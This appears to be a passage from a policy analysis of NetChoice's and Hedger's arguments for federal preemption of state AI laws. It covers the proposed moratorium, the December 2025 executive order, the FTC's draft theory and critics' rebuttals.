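In 2020 the Competitive Enterprise Institute complained about a patchwork of state privacy laws, and NetChoice makes the same complaint about state AI laws. Because companies sell AI products nationally, the argument goes, each must either adapt its product to every state or follow the strictest law everywhere, which lets one legislature set policy for the whole country. A large company can pay lawyers to manage this more easily than a start-up can. NetChoice wants federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state laws by saying so in a statute.

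In May 2025 a House committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would not have put federal rules in place of the state ones. Hedger endorsed it in a NetChoice statement, saying America could not lead "if we tie the hands of innovators with overwhelming red tape". He added that Congress should then pass AI legislation along the lines of a bipartisan House task force's 2024 report, which had favoured leaving each sector to its existing regulator. NetChoice's statement for a committee hearing that month came from his colleague Zach Lilly.

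The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July. NetChoice tried again late in the year with an unsigned article, *Congress*, which asked for a "temporary pause" and cited a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that a law like Colorado's, applied nationwide, would lead to the loss of 713,000 jobs by 2030. That estimate measures the effect of strict rules rather than of a patchwork, since every state would have the same law. In January 2026 NetChoice also joined a coalition letter for temporary preemption, which Amy Bos, its head of government affairs, signed (Americans for Prosperity, 2026).

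Opponents reply that states legislate because Congress has not. A Lawfare article that favours federal rules notes that state lawmakers give "the probability of congressional inaction" as their reason. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) warned that preemption would leave a "regulatory vacuum", and counted around 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted in 2025. NetChoice instead cites the more than 1,100 bills introduced that year, but companies only have to comply with the ones that pass. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups compared broad preemption to Section 230, the law Hedger had spent 2020 defending. The groups regard Section 230 as a shield that left families harmed by technology products without recourse.

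In testimony to Congress, Thierer defends preemption with precedents such as aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. But federal agencies set demanding rules of their own for aviation safety and drug approval. The 1998 Internet Tax Freedom Act, which he also cites, is a closer match because it only stopped states from imposing certain taxes.

Companies also already comply with state laws that differ on privacy, insurance, consumer protection and other matters. Hedger's example of the Model T weakens his argument, because states registered cars and licensed drivers under their own laws for decades, and the industry grew enormously before Congress ordered national safety standards in 1966. Some state AI laws also spare small companies. The main duties in California's SB 53, for example, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The patchwork argument is stronger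 against laws like Colorado's, which also covered businesses that merely use AI for decisions such as hiring.

### Preemption without Congress

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI output. It also threatened states with the loss of some broadband money. Representative Doris Matsui had opposed a draft of the order in a letter, calling it an attempt to "weaponize preemption doctrine" (Matsui, 2025). NetChoice applauded the final version. By June 2026, Commerce had not published its list and the FTC had missed its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

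The FTC's draft appeared on 1 July. Under the order's theory, a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers forces the developer to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. In NetChoice's (2026) comment of 31 July, which he signed, Hedger supported the aim but explained why the theory would probably fail in court. A policy statement lacks the force of law, the FTC Act's section on deception has no clause that overrides state law, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. He noted that when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, it had avoided the preemption argument and relied on constitutional rights.

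A company could therefore face federal action for complying with a state law, or state action if it relied on the FTC and did not comply. In this comment, the most carefully argued of his on AI, Hedger told an administration he supports that its preferred shortcut would not work. He asked the commission to protect companies that comply with state law in good faith, and to send Congress a report recommending a national standard with an express preemption clause.

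Hedger's best version of the patchwork argument is in the same comment. A company can comply with every state's law by following the strictest one if the laws differ only in how much they demand, but not if they demand opposite things. Hedger thought such conflicts were likely once attorneys general with opposed politics enforce vague standards such as fairness. This remains a prediction for now, because he did not name two state laws that a company cannot obey at once and suggested that the FTC identify such conflicts in its report.

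Congress had not passed a national AI framework by the autumn of 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan House draft that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and, in exchange, require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Lau and colleagues report that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

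### What the comments say about severe risk

In both OSTP comments, Hedger used the phrase "existential risks" to mean the danger that antitrust cases pose to large companies' "AI portfolios". Neither comment discusses AI that escapes human control, or a catastrophic accident or attack. He came closest in March 2025, when he wrote that current legal structures "can effectively address high-risk AI failures", but he gave no example of such a failure.

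Hedger's definition of permissionless innovation makes an exception for "a compelling case" of serious harm, but he never said what evidence would be enough. For a new AI model, much of that evidence would have to come from testing before release, and the federal guidelines on how to run those tests were among the documents he wanted reviewed and perhaps withdrawn. He may have objected only to the Biden administration's versions, since he spoke of replacing them, but he did not describe a replacement.

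His position shifted slightly in 2026. In the July comment he mentioned "severe risks" and gave child exploitation, dangerous materials and cyberattacks as examples of harm that a company may design its product to prevent. He worried that the FTC might treat a model's refusal to help with such things as deceptive while excusing the model's accidental errors. He asked for a safe harbour for guardrails built in good faith, which would protect developers that choose to have guardrails without requiring other developers to add them.

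When Trump signed a separate order on AI and security in 2026, Hedger said in a NetChoice statement that he expected a light touch from this president but feared that the arrangement "will not remain voluntary" under later ones. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of the most advanced models.
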